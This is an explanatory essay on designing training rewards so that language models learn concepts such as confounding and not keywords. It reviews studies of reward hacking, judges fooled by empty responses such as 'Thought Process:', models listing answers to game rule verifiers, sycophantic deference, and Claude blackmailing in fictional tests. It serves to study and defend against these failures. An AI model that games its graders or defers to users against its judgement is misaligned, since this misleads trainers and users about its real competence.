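A model could exploit this design with a memorised paragraph on how to spot confounding, which would help the reader with every new case even if the model had never looked at the vitamin study. Trainers can reduce this problem by including new cases that depend on the study's own facts, and by also rewarding the model's verdict. The score is also noisy and takes a lot of compute, since each comment requires several decisions from another model. For most projects, the verdict with a follow-up question looks like the best starting point.

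### Explanations that a reader can use

Researchers have trained models with rewards like the reader reward, but they have often asked the reader a different question. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an observer can use a model's explanation for one input to predict what the model will do with another. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals do. An observer would expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the observer, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

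Hase and Potts (2026) turned this measure into a reward in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave a model two-option questions with added cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted what the first model would have answered without the cue. Reasoning became a positive training example if it led to a correct prediction and a negative one otherwise. The first model also rewrote its own misleading reasoning, and rewrites that passed the same test became positive examples too.

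On logic questions, the reader caught 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer. After training, it caught 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. When the second question differed in a more general way, for instance by asking for the least instead of the most, the reader's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of four datasets, that rise came from more predictable answers rather than better explanations. Training on cues didn't carry over to these general changes, and it helped little with cues that argued against an answer.

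One of Hase and Potts's examples shows how this differs from the reader reward in the table. A user said they had eaten a donut their husband was saving and asked whether that was morally unacceptable, adding that they thought it wasn't. The model agreed with the user both before and after training. Before training, it reasoned that the offence was minor. After training, it reasoned that the act was unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. Training had made the explanation accurate but left the decision just as deferential. A reward for predictability would also give policy A full reward if A wrote "I accept every study", so it needs to be combined with a verdict reward.

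*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) came closer to rewarding explanations for their usefulness. A teacher model sees a problem together with its solution and writes an explanation. Its reward rises with the probability that a student model assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. The teacher could raise that probability by repeating the solution, so the researchers subtract a penalty for steps that the student would have found improbable given the question and the explanation so far.

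The reward uses the same problem that the explanation covers, so it is a weaker test than one on new cases. But the researchers then trained students on the explanations and tested them on other problems. Students with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5% on three maths and science tests, compared with 46.6% for students trained on reasoning from much larger models. In a similar setup, *WST* (2025) subtracts the student's average score over ten unaided attempts, so a teacher's instructions are rewarded only if they help. An instruction such as "remember that confounding is important" would get no reward if the student did no better with it.

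*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from models trained to explain their own mistakes and unusual behaviour. The explanations helped weak readers predict what the models would do, but their confident, specific and often wrong claims misled strong readers. A reward that relies on a weak reader could therefore favour explanations that would mislead a stronger one. Trainers can check for this by testing some explanations on a stronger reader that isn't used in training.

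### Paying for a reflection when it is right

A reflection such as "let me check" can end in a verdict on whether the draft answer is right. If the trainers have an answer key, they can check that verdict too. In *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote their reasoning, then a reflection, then a final answer. They received +1 if the reflection's verdict on the draft was right and −1 if it was wrong. They also received a separate reward just for including a reflection, whatever its verdict.

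They removed each in turn on grade-school maths problems, using Qwen2.5-7B. A *false endorsement* is a reflection that approves a wrong draft.

| Training | Wrong drafts endorsed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards | 11% | 85.0% |
| Without the reward for a true reflection | 20% | 84.3% |
| Without the reward for having a reflection | 13% | 83.9% |

Removing the reward for truth nearly doubled the false endorsements, even though the model was still rewarded for reflecting. Removing the reward for having a reflection made much less difference. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, so the reward for truth mainly improved what the model wrote about its answers. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the published baseline results for two models are identical in all twelve columns, which looks like a copying error.

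A model can also avoid false endorsements by calling every draft wrong. The +1 and −1 rewards discourage this when most drafts are right. If 85% are right, the average reward is −0.7 for calling everything wrong and +0.7 for approving everything. The reflection has to be right more than 85% of the time to beat approving everything. If it catches half of the wrong drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of the right ones, its average reward is about +0.77, so the model has only a small incentive to tell right drafts from wrong ones. In another test, three rounds of reflection cut false endorsements to 6%, but the share of questions answered correctly fell to 77.9% because the model had become too cautious.

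Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't check whether the reflection found the actual error. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to reward that as well with a method called RLERR, described in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*. A judge model such as GPT-4o scores the reflections in a solution from 0 to 10 on five principles. In order of priority, a reflection should judge the previous step truthfully, propose a fix, locate the error precisely, carry out a real check, and move the solution forward.

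A reflection that calls a right step wrong or a wrong step right scores at most 2, however long it is. One that says "Let me check" and then repeats the same mistake scores between 3 and 5, and one that corrects the mistake scores between 6 and 8. A reflection must therefore be accurate to get most of the credit, unlike under a rubric that adds up its criteria.

A small model trained only on right answers or only on reflection scores levelled off at 42% to 44% on the AIME 2024 maths contest. When trained on both, it peaked near 49%. This supports rewarding both, although the contest has only 30 problems. The truthfulness rule also depends on how good the judge, GPT-4o, is at maths, and it is weaker at contest problems than some of the models in the study.

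It is harder to tell whether the reflections improved. The researchers measure the share of reflection words that occur in correct solutions, but that share will rise whenever a model gets more answers right, even if it reflects no better. In a more direct test, a 7-billion-parameter model reviewed another model's answers to the 30 problems. Before training, it corrected one wrong answer and made two right ones wrong. After RLERR, it corrected nine and made one wrong. But by then it could solve 63% of the problems by itself, so it may have solved them from scratch without finding the other model's errors.

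### Words of confidence

A model can also learn to write that every study "may be confounded", which is hard to fault but uninformative. *Proper scoring rules* can make such warnings informative. They score a stated probability against what turns out to be true, so that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability it actually believes.

The best-known one is the Brier score, (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the study is confounded and 0 if it isn't. A lower score is better. To use it on verbal answers, the trainers have to assign a probability to each word or phrase. Suppose "almost certainly" means 0.95, "probably" 0.75, "possibly" 0.40 and "probably not" 0.15.

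If the real probability is *p*, the average score for stating *q* is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The model can't change the first term, so it does best by choosing the word whose number is closest to *p*. After a positive check by policy B, the probability of confounding is 0.73. "Probably" then scores 0.20 on average, "almost certainly" scores 0.25 and "possibly" scores 0.31.

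Across all the studies, a model that always writes "possibly" scores 0.24. One that writes "probably" after a positive check and "probably not" after a negative one scores a better 0.16. The vague remark is no longer an advantage, although the verdict must still be rewarded separately.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undermine a proper scoring rule. Suppose all the comments on a study follow a positive check, and half say "probably" while the other half say "almost certainly". If the study is confounded, "almost certainly" scores slightly better and gets an advantage of +1. If the study is sound, it scores much worse but still gets only −1. Studies with a positive check are confounded 73% of the time, so training pushes the model towards "almost certainly", even though its average score is worse. Trainers who use a proper scoring rule should leave out the division.

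Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained a model with another proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability that a statement gives to what happened. They taught the model to imitate flips of 100 named coins with different biases. For half of the coins, it also learned to state the chance of heads. For the rest, it could produce realistic flips but stated the bias poorly. Its statements about the 40 of these coins that the researchers then used for training scored −0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving the average for every coin.

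The researchers rewarded each statement according to how probable it made the model's own flips. The score on those 40 coins rose to 0.65. On ten held-out coins, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about as high as for a model that had learned the true biases of the other 90. Ten coins is a small test, but the model seemed to learn to describe its behaviour in general, not just to memorise 40 numbers.

Pres and colleagues applied the same idea to rules about which requests a model refuses. A panel of judge models scored how well the rules matched the responses. The accuracy of a separate auditor model, which predicted refusals from the rules, rose from 36% to 92%. The researchers could correct a mismatch by training the model to change either its stated rules or its behaviour. Training the behaviour to fit the rules cut the failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%.

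### Right answers without the rule

The basic objection to decision rewards is that policy D earns as much as B without understanding why a study fails. Something similar happened in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, which trained models on two puzzles, each with a single best solution: scheduling activities and finding the longest rising sequence in a list. Rewards for checkable answers improved the scores, but often by reinforcing superficial shortcuts.

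Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains, some travelling east and some west, and asked for a logical rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A checker that only tests whether the rule sorts these trains correctly will also accept a list of answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east". Some models wrote such lists openly. GPT-5 once wrote the list as a rule that named particular cars, which looks general but covers only the trains it was given.

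To catch this shortcut, the researchers ran each answer again on the same puzzle with the trains and cars renamed, so that a rule about red cars would still work but a list of names would fail. Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 took the shortcut 4 times and GPT-5 Nano 368 times. On the hardest quarter, Nano found a real rule for 3% of the puzzles and listed the trains for 74%. GPT-5 Mini took no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting and more than 80 at its highest. Models that weren't trained on checkable rewards took none.

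That comparison relies on guesses about how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models that had trained on such rewards took no shortcuts either. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one against each checker. With the ordinary checker, a gap opened about halfway through training between the model's score on that checker and its score on the renamed puzzles. By the end, the model scored about 3.5 points higher on the ordinary checker, out of a maximum of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment tested only one kind of puzzle and one small model, but the fix takes little extra work and didn't require anyone to read the model's reasoning.

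Renaming would also help with the medical studies. If the trainers replace vitamins with herbal tea and change the dates and places, a model that has memorised "the vitamin study is confounded" will fail. D will still pass, because the renaming leaves the phrase "chose to" unchanged. In the table, D fails the follow-up question only because it has to guess the variable. If smoking were the right answer in most of the training studies, D could learn to give that answer every time.

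### Concepts without an answer key

Many concepts don't lead to a decision that anyone can check. An answer key for "dignity" or "elegance" would be at least as open to dispute as the moral answer key that An and Du used. The follow-up and reader rewards have the same problem, because somebody has to know the right follow-up and the right decisions on the new cases.

Trainers can still use part of the procedure. People who disagree about hard cases often agree about easy ones, so trainers could score only the cases where independent experts gave the same verdict. They could also reward correct answers about facts the concept depends on. Whether keeping a promise outweighs preventing harm is disputed, but whether the person made a promise usually isn't. A model could pass both tests and still judge the hard cases badly. That is a reason to describe the reward modestly, but it doesn't make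 rewarding the word "dignity" any better.

### Why reasons can help without a word reward

The most serious evidence against relying on decisions alone comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from misbehaving to reach a goal in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant didn't misbehave. Its rate of bad behaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

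They then produced new responses to such situations with extra instructions encouraging the assistant to reason about its ethics and values. The assistant again made the right choice every time, but it was more likely to explain why. Training on the best set of these responses cut the rate to about 3%, so including the reasons evidently helped more than training on decisions alone.

Training on cases like the test didn't reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits. It also made the test less useful as a warning, because the model now passed it without being much safer elsewhere. A dataset in which *users* faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them matched the improvement on the tests with 3 million tokens, about 1/28 the size of the largest set of test-like cases, and the resulting model did best in the audits. Training on both documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's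 description of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Most of these experiments used supervised training, in which the model imitates complete examples, and none rewarded ethical vocabulary, so they don't show that trainers should reward it. In the test-like transcripts, a judge had first confirmed that the assistant made the right decision, so the model saw reasons attached to the choices they supported. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected transcripts by the score of a general preference model, which rates how good a response seems, than when they selected them by the judge's check on the decision.

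The quality of the advice mattered too. In the final step of preparing that dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. The rate of bad behaviour was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. Both versions gave ethical advice and presumably contained plenty of ethical words, so the vocabulary can't explain the difference.

The study is therefore evidence against rewarding a model only for its verdicts on a narrow set of cases. It suggests teaching the reasons through good examples in widely varied situations, then judging the model by its behavior. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning, and they report that the benefits of the documents persisted through it. They also report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards.

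The researchers worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. Their experimental models that remembered it better also tended to behave better. But none of those models had been rewarded for reciting it, and Goodhart's law suggests that with such a reward, recall might no longer predict good behavior.

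## Building counterexamples that separate the word from the concept

A verdict reward gives equal credit to policy B, which checks each study for confounding, and policy D, which looks for the phrase "chose to", as long as the phrase and the fault occur together. Trainers can make the reward favor policy B by using *counterexamples*, cases where the phrase appears without the fault or the fault appears without the phrase.

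Study summaries fall into four kinds, depending on whether the summary contains vocabulary associated with confounding and whether the study is confounded. Here is an invented example of each.

| | Confounded (reject) | Sound (accept) |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary present | Adults chose whether to take a vitamin pill. Those who took it had fewer heart attacks. The authors mention possible confounding by smoking, which they didn't record, but conclude that the pill works. | A lottery decided which adults got a vitamin pill. Those who got it had fewer heart attacks. The authors used a lottery because confounding had spoiled earlier studies. They conclude that the pill works. |
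| Vocabulary absent | Surgeons gave a new operation to the patients who seemed strong enough for it. Those patients lived longer than patients who had the old operation. The authors conclude that the new one extends life. | A computer picked patients at random for a new operation. They lived longer than patients who had the old operation. The authors conclude that the new one extends life. |

Assume that both sound studies are large and follow all their patients in the same way. A model that rejects whatever mentions confounding and accepts everything else will be right about the adults who chose their pills and the patients picked by computer. It will wrongly reject the lottery study, which suggests the word but doesn't have the fault, and wrongly accept the study of surgeons, which has the fault even though nothing in it prompts the word.

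### How many to add

Suppose the trainers have 100 studies, and judging by the word alone gives the right verdict on 90 of them. If they add 80 counterexamples, judging by the word is right on only 90 of 180, no better than a coin toss. In general, if a cue is right in *k* of *n* cases, it takes 2*k* − *n* counterexamples to lower its accuracy to 50%.

The mix matters as well as the number.

| | Original 100 | 80 added, half of each kind | 80 added, all sound studies with the word |
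|---|---|---|---|
| Word, confounded | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Word, sound | 5 | 45 | 85 |
| No word, confounded | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| No word, sound | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Right by following the word | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Right by accepting everything | 50% | 50% | 72% |

In the last column, the trainers have replaced one shortcut with another.

Policy B's check is right 80% of the time, so B earns less on the original studies than a model that follows the word. Adding thirteen counterexamples is enough to put B ahead, because the model that follows the word is then right on 90 of 113 studies, just under 80%. But a model that is unsure about a study could still follow the word, and this helps unless the word carries no information.

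Balancing the word "confounding" doesn't balance the phrase "chose to", which needs its own counterexamples. Two cues, each present or absent, combine with two possible verdicts to make eight kinds of case. Ten cues make 2,048, which is too many to cover. Training a very simple classifier to predict verdicts from individual words is an easy way to find the cues that matter. If it does much better than chance on studies it hasn't seen, the words it relies on are the next ones to balance.

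### Cases for the policy and cases for the judge

These studies are counterexamples for the policy. A judge model grades comments, so its counterexamples need to be comments that name confounding but misapply it, and comments that apply it without naming it.

| How people got the pill | Comment | Correct mark |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | "Confounding by smoking could explain the gap. Reject." | No credit |
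| Own choice | "Pill takers were older, so confounding explains their fewer heart attacks. Reject." | No credit |
| Own choice | "Vitamin buyers probably look after their hearts in other ways too, which could explain the gap. Reject." | Credit |
| Lottery | "Both groups should contain about as many smokers, so smoking is an unlikely explanation. Accept." | Credit |

Each set depends on the other. If the judge gives credit for the first comment, adding lottery studies will teach the policy to allege confounding in them too. If the judge is excellent but every study is confounded, a policy that always alleges confounding is never penalized. Trainers who use only a verdict key can skip the judge's cases.

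### Where the method comes from

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, such as "pat" and "bat", to show that a single difference in sound changes the meaning. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) applied a similar idea to training. They paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones, and positive reviews as negative ones, without making unnecessary changes.

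A simple classifier that weighs individual words had learned from the original reviews to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. The workers had no reason to edit those words, so each now appeared in both the positive and negative versions of the same review and no longer predicted whether a review was positive. The table compares training sets of about 3,400 reviews. BERT is a pretrained language model from 2018.

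| Model and training data | Correct on original reviews | Correct on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| Word classifier, originals and rewrites | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT, originals and rewrites | 88.5% | 95.1% |

A model trained on rewritten reviews has an advantage when tested on other rewritten reviews, so reviews from elsewhere are a better test. Training on the rewrites improved BERT's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on Amazon reviews, 4.1 on Yelp and 3.6 on Twitter.

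*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) used small edits for testing instead. A *contrast set* is a group of cases that are close to an original test case but usually have a different right answer. Experts wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, and for most datasets an edit took one to three minutes. A model is *consistent* on a set if it gets the original and every edited version right.

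On one reading-comprehension test, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2 on the edited ones, and it was consistent on 39% of the sets. The researchers' own scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points on the four datasets where they tested themselves, so the edits hadn't simply made the questions harder.

A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, had to decide whether "with" belongs to "talks", as in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", or to "demanded", as in "They demanded talks with great urgency". It was right on 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones. If its errors were independent, it would get both sentences in a pair right about 30% of the time, but it did so only 17.3% of the time. It evidently gave the same answer to both sentences in many pairs, as a reviewer who rejects every study would, so it got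 one right and the other wrong.

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can expose a failure but can't confirm success, because nobody can write every nearby case.

### What models learn from the edits

The training results didn't carry over to every task. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested the method on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Training on edited examples helped no more than training on a similar number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made models less robust on difficult cases.

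Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose a picture caption mentions two children eating pizza, and workers turn "The two children are eating" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". If every edit changes the verb, the model can learn to rely only on verbs, and it may miss the contradiction in "The three children are eating". The number of children matters too, but it stays the same when the right answer changes, so the model can learn to ignore it.

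They proved a version of this for a simplified linear model in which the relevant and irrelevant features start out equally strong. In that model, editing only some of the relevant features is worse than editing none if the edited ones carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal. They then trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on separate sets of 1,400 inference examples, each set with one type of edit.

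| Training data | Correct on insertions | Correct on word swaps | Correct on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Word swaps | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

Training on one type of edit helped with that type and often hurt with others. Training on whole-phrase replacements, the broadest type, hurt the least. But on a set of yes-or-no questions, training on word swaps improved accuracy on every type tested.

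The edits can also introduce new cues. A worker in a hurry can turn almost any sentence into a contradiction by adding "not", and a model can learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Joshi and He found that crowd workers' edits had strengthened both this bias and a bias towards judging pairs of sentences by how many words they share.

The equivalent mistake with confounding is to make every confounded study sound by adding a lottery. The trainers would get a model that looks for lotteries. They need confounded studies that avoid the phrase "chose to" and differ from one another:

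- Doctors give the pill to the patients who seem most likely to benefit.
- One factory offers its workers the pill, and the same factory has just opened a gym.
- A lottery assigns the pill, but the researchers compare the people who actually swallowed it with everyone else.

The last of these is confounded despite the lottery, because people who take their pills as instructed may be careful about their health in other ways.

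Looser edits are another way to get variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings training on these rewrites worked better than training on careful human edits. In testing, though, when a model fails on a loosely edited case, it's harder to tell which change caused the failure.

All of these experiments trained classifiers on labelled examples, so although they show what can go wrong with counterexamples, they don't show how often it would happen under GRPO.

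### Giving the concept an invented name

Another way to separate the word from the concept is to replace the word with an invented one. The prompt could explain that a journal says "velting" when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and ask the model to review studies in the journal's terms. A model that can use the concept should find velting in the surgeons' study, say that the analysis needs to adjust for the patients' strength, and reject the study. It shouldn't find any in the lottery study. A model that has only a habit of naming the concept might keep writing "confounding", or put "velting" in every comment.

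A harder version redefines the old word. If the journal uses "confounding" to mean an arithmetic error in a table, then the word belongs in a comment on a lottery study with a wrong total, but not in one on the surgeons.

Following an unfamiliar definition is extra work, so even a model that understands the concept well can be expected to lose some accuracy. Trainers can give the same test to a copy of the model saved before reward training. If accuracy drops by 4 points for the earlier copy and 20 for the trained model, training has probably tied the model's judgement more closely to the word.

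Policy D could pass this test by writing "velting" whenever "chose to" appears, so the test should use the invented name with all four kinds of study. The test also works on judges. If we replace the name in a comment with the invented one and give the judge its definition, the mark shouldn't change.

If the judge rewards the name itself, a model can learn to repeat whatever term the prompt has just defined, even when trainers use a new name in every training batch so that no particular word is worth learning.

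### Judges that a colon can fool

The most extreme hollow response has no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such responses when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer and replied YES or NO. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model's entire response was "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and the judge marked about 90% of its responses correct.

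The researchers then gave twelve judges ten responses that contained no answer: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from three maths datasets and two general reasoning datasets. The table shows how often each judge replied YES. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one dataset.

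| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

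Other developers trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically for judging, and the two Master-RMs are the researchers' own. Claude 4 Sonnet did worst on the blank space, accepting it on 57.7% of problems from a high-school maths dataset. A low average is only slightly reassuring, because a policy in training needs only one phrase that works. A search for sentences similar to the ten found more that worked, including "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted on half of the grade-school maths problems.

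Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter judges combined good judgement with few false positives, while the 32- and 72-billion ones were fooled more often. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the problem itself, compares its own answer with the reference, and replies YES if they match, without properly considering the response. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one of the general reasoning datasets. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes gave mixed results, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

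To repair the judge, they trained it on counterexamples. They started with the 160,000 marked responses used to train Multi-sub RM, then had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, typically something like "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average", and labelled it NO. None of the ten test responses appeared in this data.

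The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, was almost never fooled, and it agreed with human markers about as well as Multi-sub RM did. These two make the fairest comparison because they share a base model and most of their training data. The base model was fooled 12.6% of the time on average. Ordinary judge training reduced that to 1.1%, and adding the truncated answers reduced it to 0.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the ordinary examples, and the counterexamples mainly helped with the worst cases.

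The researchers didn't train a policy against the new judge, so we don't know how well it would work against a model that is learning to exploit its weaknesses. They also don't report separately how it scores short correct answers. All 20,000 added responses were short and wrong, which could teach the judge to mark answers wrong just because they are short.

Trainers could do the same for "confounding" by cutting good comments down to openings such as "To assess this study, we need to consider confounding". They would have to read each opening, because a good reviewer may put the whole objection in the first sentence.

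### Attacking the rubric before training

A judge can also apply its criteria perfectly even when those criteria miss the point. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps before training begins. Its method, RubricArmor, alternates between attack and repair.

In the attack, a language model writes a response that meets every criterion but still fails the task in some important way. In one example, the response correctly says that Paris is the capital of France but adds that it is in Asia, an error that loses no marks under a rubric that only covers the capital. A separate model confirms that the response earns full marks, and a quality judge without access to the rubric confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another model then rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the flawed response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer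 agrees the change is justified. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row produce no change.

The researchers compared rubrics on pairs of responses where one was known to be better, counting how often each rubric gave the better response the higher score.

| How the rubric was made | Better response scored higher |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the question | 70.1% |
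| Attacker describes a fault but writes no response | 71.7% |
| Attacker writes a response with no deliberate fault | 72.8% |
| Best of the competing methods | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise a rubric in the abstract achieved little. The other models needed an actual flawed response to check. The improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them, since the number per rubric rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one set of questions.

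The researchers then trained three small models with GRPO on 2,000 real user questions. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some margins were small. On one test that adjusts for length, the weakest model's win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with RubricArmor and to 22.8% with the best competing rubric. The strongest model's win rate rose from 40.0% to 42.4% with RubricArmor and to 42.2% with the best competing rubric.

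These results are only indirect evidence that the trained models exploited their rubrics less, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They don't report a measure comparable to the exploitation rate in the earlier rubric experiments. The attacker, the quality judge and the repairer also use the same underlying model, so any fault it can't detect will remain after every round.

RubricArmor would quickly catch the criterion "mentions confounding", because a poor review can easily satisfy it. But it attacks the rubric for one question at a time, so it can't detect that a policy repeats the same memorised argument about smokers in every review.

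### Revising the rubric during training

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) give pairs of questions to the policy. They start from a fault they call *vacuous credit*, where a judge marks a criterion as met although nothing in the response could meet it. In one example, the rubric requires the model to ask where a heart patient lives, and the judge gives credit to a response that only says guidelines differ between regions.

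To measure this, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything relevant to the criterion. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, still gave credit to 82.0% of them, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and kept the relevant content, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the relevant content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements did. Some of the deletions may have been incomplete, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

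During training, MetaRubric pairs each question with a version that changes one relevant fact, such as a patient's age, and gives each version its own rubric. The judge gives every criterion three scores, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. A small reader model also answers multiple-choice questions from the response alone, and its score contributes to the reward.

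At the end of each stage, the method increases the weight of criteria that the policy often fails, by a factor of at most 1.2. A model may also propose clearer wording for a criterion. The new wording is adopted only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel on 20 held-out cases and a reviewer confirms that the requirement has not changed. The reviewer's check prevents the rubric from drifting towards whatever the policy already does.

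Fan and Yoon report that MetaRubric beat GRPO with a fixed judge by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points on PubMedQA, a test of 500 questions about medical research. But three other common training methods also beat plain GRPO on that test.

| Accuracy on PubMedQA | Fixed judge, GRPO | Best other method | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
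| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

For Qwen3-8B, the lead over the best alternative is one question. Each result comes from one training run, so a difference this small could easily be luck.

Removing the checks on content and evidence lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 1.2 points on a hard set of health conversations and its image-reading counterpart's score by 2.6 points on dental X-rays. Freezing the rubric lowered the scores more, by 3.2 and 4.4 points. But a new model trained on the finished rubric from the start scored only 9.0 on the health conversations, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for GRPO with a fixed judge. The revisions may have suited the mistakes the first model was making at the time.

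It's also unclear whether MetaRubric prevents vacuous credit. Fan and Yoon don't repeat the deletion test with the new scoring, and the model that decides whether the required content is present is GPT-5.4-mini, one of the two judges that had failed to notice when it was missing. Pairing also puts responses to both versions of a question into the same GRPO group, so if one version is easier, a mediocre answer to it can get more reinforcement than a good answer to the other.

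### A loop for use in training

Trainers can combine parts of these methods. Suppose a policy has started to write "Pill takers may smoke less, so reject" about studies that assigned the pills by lottery, and the judge gives these answers full marks.

1. **Find outputs that earn reward and fail the specification.** Every few hundred updates, take a random sample of highly rewarded comments and have people, or a stronger judge that plays no part in training, check them. If they find no failures in 300 comments, the true rate is probably below 1%.
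2. **Find out what failed.** Here the judge did, by giving credit for an objection that a lottery rules out. If the rubric had asked only for "a possible confounder", the rubric would need the repair. If the policy had seen hardly any lotteries, the mix of studies would.
3. **Turn the failure into cases of both kinds.** The judge gets this comment on a lottery study, marked wrong, and the same comment on a study where people chose their pills, marked right. The policy gets new studies with random assignment where nobody recorded smoking, and new confounded studies where smoking is irrelevant.
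4. **Retrain the judge or the policy, or both.** If the policy has already picked up the habit, it may be easier to go back to a checkpoint from before the habit spread than to train it away.
5. **Test on cases from another source.** Someone who hasn't seen the failures should write these, preferably about a different subject.

The last step is the easiest to neglect because the failures from the first step already look like a usable test. But a model trained on those failures can pass without improving much on other cases, as happened in Anthropic's experiments with Claude. Gardner and colleagues also wrote their contrast sets without using models, because cases built around one model's mistakes reflect that model's quirks.

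### Signs of failure

The simplest check is to measure how often the model uses the word. If 40% of studies are confounded, policy B writes "confounding" in 44% of its comments, so a rate that climbs to 70% means something has gone wrong. A steady rate proves less, because a model that writes the word at random in 40% of its comments would have nearly the same rate as B. Trainers should therefore track the rate separately for confounded and sound studies. For B, those figures are 80% and 20%, and if they converge, the word is becoming a less reliable sign of confounding. Adding counterexamples also changes the expected overall rate, because it alters the share of confounded studies.

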